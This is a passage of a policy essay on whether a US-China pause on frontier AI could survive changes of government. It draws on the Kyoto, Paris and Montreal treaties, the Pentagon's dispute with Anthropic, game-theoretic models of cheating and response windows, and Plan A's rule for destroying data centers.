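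Thorbecke argues that safety talks should be kept apart from trade for this reason, and reports that a social media account tied to Chinese state television has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Japan's naval officers made a similar complaint about the five-to-three ratio. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A cap that froze that gap would be easier for Washington to accept in the first year, but Beijing would find it harder to keep to by the tenth. Plan A avoids this problem by letting other countries' companies catch up, though American voters and generals would then have to accept losing the lead.

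Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees frontier AI safety as the modern version of the interests Washington and Moscow shared in the Cold War, such as preventing an accidental nuclear launch. He doubts that either government would give up using AI to find secret flaws in software or to recruit spies, however dangerous these abilities are in other hands. The two countries might therefore agree to keep AI under control without agreeing to limit most of the uses that make this difficult.

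### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Armed forces also resist limits from their own side. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either, but that it must be free to use the models for any lawful purpose and a supplier could not set its rules. When talks broke down in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

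Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different conclusions, partly because the government had used two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October the company asked all the court's judges to reconsider, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

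Anthropic's terms were a private company's limits on a government rather than a government's own AI restraint, but the dispute is still evidence of what a defense ministry will put up with. One of the two limits was close to what Bessent described in November as a major achievement of the president's trip. The government was apparently willing to promise Xi in general terms what it had refused to promise a supplier in a contract that a court could enforce. One could defend this, since elected officials arguably should decide how an army fights, and a company's refusal in the middle of a war could get people killed. But the same objections would apply to an international inspector or a domestic regulator who told the Pentagon to stop a training run.

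Exempting the military from a compute cap would reduce the Pentagon's opposition and make the cap easier for Congress to pass. But China and the United States would each have to believe that the other's classified data centers were doing only small, harmless training runs.

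## Kyoto, Paris and Montreal: climate and ozone agreements that lapsed or held

AI restraint could cost countries a great deal of income, unlike arms control treaties, which cost their members little. Climate treaties are a closer comparison because every large economy burns fossil fuels. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, has left the Paris Agreement twice, and will leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in February 2027. Yet it has stayed in the Montreal Protocol, which bans gases that destroy the ozone layer, under every president since Ronald Reagan.

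### Kyoto

In 1992 governments agreed on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set general aims but no binding limits. They planned to add limits for richer countries at a meeting in Kyoto in December 1997. That July the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution from Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited richer countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period. The vote had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so the Senate was unlikely to approve either kind of agreement.

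The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it anyway in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. On 13 March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001). He cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote as evidence of a consensus against it. He also dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, saying that limits would raise electricity prices during an energy shortage.

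The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol under Clinton but never ratified it, so Bush abandoned a signature rather than withdrawing from the treaty. Clinton didn't have the Senate votes needed for ratification, yet other governments had spent more than two years planning around his promise. China could make the same mistake by relying on an AI treaty that an American president had signed without those votes.

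The Kyoto Protocol survived Bush's decision, but other governments had to make concessions to bring it into force. It could take effect only when countries that produced at least 55% of richer countries' carbon dioxide in 1990 had ratified it. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia 17%, so it could not take effect without Russia once the United States had rejected it. The other governments let Russia, Japan and Canada count more of the carbon that their forests absorb toward their targets. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol six months later. It took effect in February 2005.

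Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 under a Liberal government and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 Peter Kent, the environment minister in a Conservative government, announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion, mostly on credits from other countries. Under the protocol's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30% added. Governments can usually leave an agreement before a foreseeable penalty applies, as Canada did. Its exit took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended.

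Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that remained bound by their targets met them, though nine had to use emissions credits. This is less impressive than it sounds because the two countries most likely to fail had dropped out, and much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in Russia and eastern Europe in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed.

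Kyoto's first targets ran out at the end of 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused new targets for 2013 to 2020, and the countries that accepted them ratified so slowly that the extension came into force on 31 December 2020, the day it ended. Elections could also bring a country into the protocol. Australia's conservative government had refused to ratify it, but Australia ratified in December 2007, days after Labor took office, according to United Nations records.

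### Joining and leaving Paris by letter

The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement designed it partly to avoid a vote in the US Senate. Each government writes its own pledge and must file a new one every five years, but it has no legal duty to meet the pledge. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that a clause said richer countries "shall" set economy-wide emissions targets, which would have created such a duty. The organizers changed the word to "should" and treated the change as a technical correction.

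President Barack Obama could argue that the Paris Agreement didn't need the Senate's consent, and he accepted it on his own authority. His successors didn't need anyone's consent to leave or rejoin it.

| Date | What happened | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Obama accepted the agreement | A document sent to the United Nations |
| 4 November 2019 | Trump gave notice, on the first day the agreement allowed | A letter |
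| 4 November 2020 | The United States left, the day after the election Trump lost | A year's wait |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States returned | A letter from Joe Biden on his first day in office, and 30 days' wait |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump gave notice again | A letter |
| 27 January 2026 | The United States left again | A year's wait |

Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's waiting periods delayed it for 41 months. The United States was then out for only 107 days. The second exit took a year.

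Skipping the Senate was probably the only way Obama could join the Paris Agreement, but it let each later president reverse the previous one's decision with a letter, and both parties now expect this. An AI agreement joined the same way would be just as easy to leave, and a four-year US absence would do far more damage to an AI pause than to a climate agreement.

### The exit from the climate convention

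On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the 1992 convention as well, along with 65 other international bodies. His government gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). As of early December 2026 the United States is still a member, though it has stopped reporting its emissions and paying its share of the convention's budget. No other country has announced that it will leave.

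This exit could be much harder to undo. The Senate approved the convention by 92 to 0 in 1992, and nobody knows whether that approval would still count after a withdrawal. Carbon Brief asked several experts for its *Q&A*, and they disagreed. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, sees a "very strong case" that a future president could rejoin without another vote. Michael Gerrard of Columbia points out that no court has tested this theory. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, believes a new vote is necessary and there is "no way back now" for the United States.

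If Depledge is right, a president who wanted to rejoin the convention would need two-thirds of the Senate to support a cause that one party opposes. Without that vote, the United States could not rejoin the Paris Agreement either, because only members of the convention can belong to it. If Hathaway is right, rejoining both would take about four months.

The Senate's approval did not stop Trump from leaving. Sue Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that under the mainstream legal view, a president can withdraw from a treaty alone. Congress could forbid this by law, as it has for NATO, but Trump would surely veto such a bill. Requiring a Senate vote can therefore be a poor way to protect a treaty if it makes joining and rejoining hard but not leaving. If the Senate approved an AI treaty in 2029 and a new president left it in 2033,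 the president elected in 2036 might be unable to rejoin.

### What the American exits changed

No other country has followed the United States out of Paris. Nearly 200 countries attended the annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, but the US government stayed away for the second year running. American governors and members of Congress went anyway and promised that the country would return "with humility", as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. Because the United States has now left Paris twice, other governments have little reason to plan around that promise.

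American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, according to the annual report of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). That was 70% of the total increase in the 124 countries where emissions went up, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *UN projections say world is losing ground*. UNEP attributes the American rise to growing demand for electricity and a return to coal. The United States was a member of the Paris Agreement throughout 2025, but membership did not restrain the president who gave notice of withdrawal and whose policies were behind the rise.

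The report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to global temperatures by 2100. UNEP projects 2.6°C of warming if every remaining country keeps its pledge. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C, although part of the difference comes from revised estimates of past emissions. The projection under policies already in force is 2.8°C in both reports.

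It is harder to tell whether other countries have lowered their ambitions. Climate Resource's *One year on how the US Paris exit reshapes global climate projections* (2026) found that governments' combined pledges for 2035 are broadly in line with their mid-century goals. But by October 2026 only about two-thirds of countries had filed the new pledges due in February 2025, according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Argentina filed in November, after a two-year delay, and loosened its emissions limit (Avramow, 2026, *Falta de ambición*). Its president, Javier Milei, is an ally of Trump but was hostile to climate policy long before the second US exit.

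Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks other countries ease off when the largest historical polluter does little, so UNEP's estimate is probably too low. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what these countries would have pledged if the United States had stayed in the Paris Agreement. In *United States Non-Cooperation and the Paris Agreement*, Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2018) expected other large emitters to keep their policies because they had adopted them for domestic reasons. They thought losing American money would do more harm. This has held up fairly well, and Trump has since canceled $4 billion promised to the UN's Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries. They also thought American emissions were unlikely to rise without new federal policies, but emissions rose in 2025.

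The United States has also worked against climate agreements from outside. In 2025 it threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping, according to Carbon Brief, and governments postponed the plan.

### Was Paris resilient or undemanding?

The Paris Agreement has survived two exits by the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, and its defenders can point to some progress. When governments adopted it, scientists projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Depledge argues that an American exit ten years ago would have been a serious threat, but that the transition is now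 too far along for the system to collapse.

The Paris Agreement may have held because it required so little of its members. Even if every government kept its current pledge, global emissions would fall by only 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP says they need to fall by 45% to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. A government that misses its target faces no penalty. Much of the progress also came from cheap solar panels, which countries would have bought without a treaty, although Paris may have encouraged some of the investment that made them cheap.

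The critics seem to better explain why no other government left the Paris Agreement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that governments keep treaties that require little of them, which fits Paris better than it fits most arms control. A government that finds its pledge inconvenient can weaken it, as Argentina did, and avoid the embarrassment of quitting.

An AI agreement in which each government set its own compute cap would probably survive several changes of president too, but it would hardly slow anyone down. An American exit would also weaken it much more than it would a climate agreement. Every tonne of carbon that Europe cuts still helps when the United States pollutes more, but a pause in China and Europe would achieve little if American companies went on to build superintelligence.

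### Barrett's account of self-enforcing treaties

The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why environmental treaties tend to be either small or weak. Since no authority can force a government to stay, a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simplified example shows how this limits membership. Suppose cutting pollution costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that cuts alone loses 7. If four countries cut together, each gains 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one of the four left, the other three would each get 3 × 3 − 10 = −1 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the country that left would get 0. All four therefore stay.

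With five members, each would gain 5. But any one of them could leave and get 4 × 3 = 12, because the other four would still gain by continuing. Membership therefore falls back to four, even in a world of 190 countries that would all be better off if everyone cut emissions.

Kyoto's members faced this problem after 2001. They carried on without the United States, which shared the benefit of their cuts without paying for them. Barrett concluded that a treaty can keep many members only when it achieves little more than they would have achieved separately, which reasonably describes Paris. The Montreal Protocol is the main exception. It has 198 members, more than almost any other treaty, and has nearly eliminated the gases it was designed to ban.

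### Why the ozone treaty lasted

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0.

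At the time, the US government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Had the United States acted alone, it would have paid the same and gained $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost. In Barrett's terms, the country's benefit from its own cuts far exceeded their cost, so it had little reason to leave the treaty, whatever other countries did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) compares these figures with estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Those climate estimates probably left out much of the damage from warming, but the gap between the two treaties is too large for that to explain all of it.

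The ozone treaty was cheap to comply with because industry could develop substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years and had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when the threat of new rules faded. In 1986 it supported international limits, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The scientific evidence had grown stronger, and DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and customers would not pay more for a substitute while the old gases stayed cheap. American companies also feared that the United States would restrict CFCs alone and leave the market to European rivals. A treaty removed that danger and created demand for DuPont's new products.

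Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop buying goods that contained them. South Korea exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, so it would have lost customers by staying out, and it joined in 1992. As more countries joined, those outside lost more trade. This changed the calculation in Barrett's example, since a country that left would lose trade with every remaining member. The threat was so effective that members rarely had to impose the restrictions.

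China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because richer countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and owned the substitutes for the chemicals responsible. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to pay their costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of projects, a small sum compared with the benefits.

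Members of the Montreal Protocol also tightened its limits quickly, agreeing within five years to replace the original 50% cut in CFCs with a ban in richer countries from 1996. A two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for a gas that the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new gas requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

American presidents who disliked other environmental treaties kept the Montreal Protocol. George W. Bush, who had rejected Kyoto, supported a faster phaseout of a later group of gases in 2007. In 2020 Trump signed a law cutting hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. American manufacturers of the next generation of gases had lobbied for the law. In 2022 the Senate approved a treaty amendment covering hydrofluorocarbons by 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. The treaty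 was not among the 66 bodies that Trump decided to leave in January 2026.

Companies and farmers weakened parts of the Montreal Protocol. Strawberry and tomato growers in the United States relied on methyl bromide, a pesticide that harms the ozone layer. In 2005, the deadline for richer countries to stop using it, the Bush administration obtained exemptions for more than a third of the country's original use. Over the next decade those exemptions shrank almost to nothing as growers found alternatives. In 2025 Trump's Environmental Protection Agency proposed giving some businesses more time to give up hydrofluorocarbons. If substitutes keep improving, such exemptions may delay a rule without ending it.

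### Which of Montreal's conditions AI could have

| Condition | In the ozone treaty | In an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint pays even for a country acting alone | Yes, for the United States | Only if its leaders greatly fear their own AI |
| Harmless substitutes | New gases did the same job | Existing models and narrow medical AI, for some uses |
| Producers gain from the rule | DuPont sold the substitutes | Auditors gain; the leading developers lose |
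| Trade measures against outsiders | Bans on CFCs and goods containing them | Denying them AI chips |
| Money for poorer countries | A fund and ten extra years | Cheap access to AI that the agreement allows |
| Regular adjustment | Two-thirds majority, no new ratification | Possible, if members accept it |
| Cheating shows up by itself | CFCs can be measured in the air | No equivalent |

Members of an AI agreement could copy some of these conditions fairly easily. Poorer countries would ask for AI services as well as money, and a country that already gets good medical and teaching software through an agreement would have a reason to stay. Adjusting limits matters more for AI than it did for ozone, because a fixed compute cap gets looser every year as training methods improve. Plan A's members raise their common limit together, and the same procedure could lower a compute cap as methods improve.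 But governments may be reluctant to let a majority tighten a rule on something so important to their armies, and a two-thirds vote means little with only two leading countries.

The condition that AI most clearly lacks is a safe substitute. A company that switched from CFCs to another gas could make the same refrigerator without damaging the ozone layer. If a compute cap pushes companies to find more efficient training methods, they get an equally capable and equally dangerous model. Alignment research might eventually produce a substitute that delivers most of the benefits and stays under human control. But DuPont's chemists had promising candidates before the treaty, while in 2026 no developer has a method that reliably aligns a superintelligent system.

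A secret training run would also be harder to detect than a violation of the Montreal Protocol, because it leaves no comparable trace in the air of other countries. In 2018, scientists who sample the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, although the protocol's members had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and neither group needed permission to inspect any site. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

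Barrett's model gives more reason for optimism about the number of countries involved. If only two countries can build frontier AI, neither could openly leave an agreement and expect the other to carry on alone. That could hold an agreement between Washington and Beijing together without an outside enforcer, as in Gan's example, at least until a later leader who thought the danger was smaller saw no gain in staying. By contrast, the ozone treaty's benefits to the United States were so much greater than its costs that no plausible change of opinion would have made it a loss.

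Trade measures could help an AI agreement restrain countries outside it. Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whereas dozens of countries could make CFCs, so members could more easily stop an outsider from catching up than Montreal's members could. This advantage would shrink as China built up its own chip industry. Finke assumes a less favorable case, in which members face only minor material penalties and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation did not keep Canada in Kyoto or the United States in Paris.

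It would be much harder to withhold chips from one of the two countries that matter most. The ozone treaty's trade bans worked partly because the United States and Europe had both joined and the countries outside needed their markets. If a new American president left an AI agreement, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to refuse to supply their most powerful ally. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military protection, and the United States has already threatened tariffs over a plan on shipping emissions. They would probably keep supplying American companies.

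## Why a pause becomes harder to keep as it lengthens

A pause in AI development would probably become harder to keep as it lengthened. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep learning, so a government that broke the pause in its fourth year would get a more powerful model, in less time after the breach, than one that broke it in the first. The ozone treaty, by contrast, became easier to keep as it aged, because better substitutes left its members with less to gain by breaking it.

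### The shrinking response window

Gan calculates how quickly this could happen. In the main example, two countries agree to a 36-month pause at the point where AI can do the work of machine learning engineers. One country is six months ahead. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so their computing power after *t* months is

**K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt)**

where K₀ is the starting amount and *g* is ln 2 ÷ 6, which makes it double every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips only double the speed.

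Suppose the country that is behind secretly resumes development. Its own research speeds up as its computing power grows. It also copies methods the leader has already worked out, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At first, copying accounts for 81% of its progress, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and restart.

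The follower needs less time to catch up as the pause lengthens, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. By month 24, each country's computing power has grown 16-fold, the follower's own research runs four times as fast, and the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

Cheating becomes more expensive to deter when there is less time to catch it. With the payoffs described earlier (2.5 for pausing together, 1.0 for racing), a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating. If the time available halves, inspectors must work twice as intensively to keep the chance at 32%. The cost of the extra inspections reduces what each country gains by not racing.

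| Month of the pause | Computing power | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 2× | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 4× | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 8× | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 18.9 | 8.9× | 6.89 months | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 16× | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the window reaches 6.89 months, and monitoring cancels the whole gain from cooperating. After that, a pause with enough inspection to deter cheating is worth less to both countries than racing, and a pause with less inspection invites cheating. The governments can no longer sustain cooperation, although neither has changed its aims.

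How long the pause can last depends on the conditions. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer, and Gan finds that it lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot sustain a pause even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after catching the cheater, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

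### How far to trust the date

The direction of this result is more reliable than the date, because the inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. The growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Increasing the time needed to reach top-expert AI at full speed from 18 months to 36 moves the date only to month 19.1.

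The assumed cost of monitoring looks high. Even at the start, it takes 57% of what each country gains by cooperating, whereas Plan A estimates that verification would add no more than 1% to the cost of a new data center. If that estimate is even roughly right, the two countries could afford enough monitoring for much longer. But cheap inspections don't give a government more time to act on what they reveal. By the same equations, that time would shrink to about a month by the end of a five-year pause.

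The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes the frozen frontier. But the leader then restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The shrinking window is therefore dangerous only if a country could use a short lead, for example to break into its rival's military networks.

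Greater danger makes a pause more valuable but makes the threat to restart less believable. In the main example, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the AI Futures Project's scenario implies about 80%. At that level, a leader who caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join a race that would probably end in disaster, so the threat would not deter the rival. In Gan's calculation, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

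### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A pauses AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Those 60 months are about three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example. Two differences between the plans have opposite effects.

Computing power grows more slowly in the Plan A scenario than it has recently. Forethought quotes a supplement to the scenario in which the world's stock of computing power doubles every one to three years from 2034. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months.

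The countries in Plan A are also more alike, because companies elsewhere have caught up by 2035. When countries are equal, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so Gan instead measures how long the cheater would need to build a decisive lead. The table defines a decisive lead as the progress made in the first 12 months at full speed. It shows the last month in which cooperation works. The first row uses Gan's figures, and the other rows use the same equations with slower growth.

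| Computing power doubles every | One country six months ahead | Two equal countries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Gan's assumption) | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| 9 months (recent chip sales) | about 27 | 17 |
| 12 months (Plan A, fastest) | about 35 | 22 |
| 18 months (Plan A, middle) | about 50 | 31 |
| 36 months (Plan A, slowest) | more than 90 | 60 |

Between equals, the pause would last until 2040 only at the slowest growth rate. At the middle rate, cooperation would end about halfway through. The comparison is rough because Plan A would pause AI at a more advanced level than the model assumes, and cheaper monitoring would make all the dates later.

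Governments could slow the growth of computing power only by limiting chips, which a freeze on training doesn't do. Leaving existing models in use makes a freeze affordable, but it also keeps chips profitable, and many of the chips that companies buy to serve customers could later train new models.

### What a restart would look like

The same growth makes an open collapse of the pause more dangerous. Forethought calculates that computing power in Plan A rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, ten times as much computing power would make a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times faster. A cycle that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, the speedup is smaller, and the cycle would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

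At those speeds, a government that suspected its rival of preparing to restart would be tempted to restart first. A fixed notice period would also protect the other side less each year, since a country could do far more in six months in 2039 than it could in 2031.

A faster restart isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that each step up in capability carries the same danger however quickly a company takes it. In that model, catching up quickly after an early pause reduces risk because the company spends fewer months exposed along the way. If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, a fast restart could add risk instead. That seems more likely when catching up takes only days, because nobody could study one model before the next arrived.

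### Changes that governments cannot undo

Governments can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget a training method. Barnett lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades how hard each is to reverse. The last column below covers whether a freeze on training would prevent each one.

| Development | Can governments reverse it? | Does a freeze on training prevent it? |
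|---|---|---|
| More efficient training methods | Almost impossible | Only if governments also restrict research |
| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Yes, while everyone complies |
| Companies learn to train one model across many small sites | Difficult | Only if governments also restrict research |
| Large numbers of chips end up where nobody tracks them | Difficult | Partly, since smuggling may continue |
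| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | No, if existing models stay in use |

Barnett notes that if training methods keep improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and a compute cap would then no longer prevent dangerous training. Restricting research is more practical than it sounds because few people can advance the frontier, but it would become much harder once AI systems could do the research themselves. Plan A lets companies study new methods as long as they publish them, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using every forbidden method at once.

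Dependence on AI does little to weaken a freeze that leaves existing models in use, but it would make switching those models off much more painful. Barnett also expects opposition to restraint to grow because of investments that assume continued progress and people's hopes for medical breakthroughs.

Nobody knows how to recognize the point of no return in advance, so Barnett advises governments to act early. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that they can also act too early. Safety research on weak models may not apply to stronger ones, and a wasted pause leaves the world with more chips and less political will for another. The author, who helped write Plan A, guesses that the chance of a great future is 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20% with none.

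### Plan A's destruction rule

Plan A would make the build-up of chips reversible. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centers built since it began. The United States would build its new centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its in Canada. If either country's troops moved in, the staff would wreck the chips before leaving. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Each side would keep a protected reserve about the size of what it had before the deal, so a collapse would return both roughly to where they started.

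In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he wants destruction to be so costly that nobody would resort to it over a tariff, but unlikely to start a world war.

The weakest part of the plan is whether a government would actually punish a breach by destroying its rival's data centers. Forethought points out that fear of retaliation, which deters countries from launching a nuclear strike, would here protect the cheater, because the punisher would lose its own data centers in return. To keep the cheater from quickly rebuilding, the punisher would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and by the late 2030s these could make up most of the physical economy.

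China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power by 2040 and China has 20%, but the United States holds 80% of the protected reserves and China 8%. If Beijing enforced the rule in response to an American breach, its computing power would go from more than half of America's to a tenth.

Kokotajlo partly concedes the point with an example in which a new, very pro-AI president breaks the deal several years in, after American companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments doubt this but aren't terrified, and he thinks they might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres". He argues that they would hold back only if they judged the danger to be fairly low, and that the world would still have gained several slower years. That is a reasonable defense of Plan A against racing now. But the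 deal in his example breaks under a new president, and a rule that fails then does little to hold the deal together through elections.

The rule could also destroy data centers by mistake. A critic argues in the essay *AI 2040* that radar can show when a rival has launched missiles, whereas experts may disagree over whether a training run is dangerous. Friedman adds that a government might rush to use data centers it expected to lose. Davidson, who wrote the Forethought critique, suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but people would lose their last chance to notice a false alarm.

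The threat is most believable in the first year or two, when there is little to destroy. It becomes less believable as the economy comes to depend on the new data centers, which is also when a collapse would be most dangerous.

### Fewer chips or safer models

Davidson would rather not build the chips at all. He outlines an alternative for Forethought in which governments ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the response window stops shrinking if computing power stops growing. If the deal failed, countries would need time to build more computing power before they could race at full speed.

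Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he prefers his own version but would be very happy with this one. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and nobody can uninvent it. Spare computing power would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in text people can read.

Davidson's best argument is that governments that begin by limiting chips can allow more later, while those that begin by allowing them would have to persuade companies to scrap very valuable property. Starting with few chips therefore seems better for a deal that must survive several governments, even if more chips would help safety research. The people who build data centers would not like this, but the voters who rejected data centers in 2026 would.

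A longer pause could make restarting less dangerous by giving safety research more time. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 27% after a 12-month joint pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish its climb ends the danger from the other one. If both countries finish their climbs, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

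Even if safety research succeeds during a pause, extending the pause becomes harder to justify politically. The first year removes 53 percentage points of risk, the second about 20 and the third only about 4. The perceived risk avoided by one more year therefore falls quickly, while the gain given up by waiting does not. That is a good reason to end the pause if the research has succeeded, but companies would make the same argument to a president if the research had only seemed to succeed.

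### When time helps

An agreement can also grow stronger with age. Gan's game covers one decision at a time, but Gan acknowledges that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, because each country would have more future cooperation to lose by cheating. Officials on both sides would also get used to inspections and learn to tell a paperwork error from a secret training run.

Experience could also lower the cost of monitoring, but it would have to do so quickly. In the model, at month 36 adequate monitoring would have to cost half of what the main example assumes, and at month 60 about a sixth. Reductions that large are possible if software does most of the work, but much less likely if monitoring depends on people guarding buildings.

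The ozone treaty and the American halt on nuclear tests offer some support for this more hopeful view, but in both cases substitutes for what was given up became available over time, and there is still no substitute for AI.

A new inspection agency is weakest in its first years, but at that stage each country still has months to respond to cheating. By the fifth year the agency might be well established, but its inspectors could have only weeks to report cheating.

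## Exit clauses, duration and withdrawal costs in an AI agreement

Negotiators can decide whether an AI agreement has an end date, which reasons for leaving count, how much warning a government must give before it leaves and what it loses by leaving. They can also settle in advance when the limits should loosen for everyone, which gives an impatient government something to wait for. They can't control how long a country has to respond to a rival's secret progress, because that depends mostly on chips and research.

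### When the text is silent on leaving

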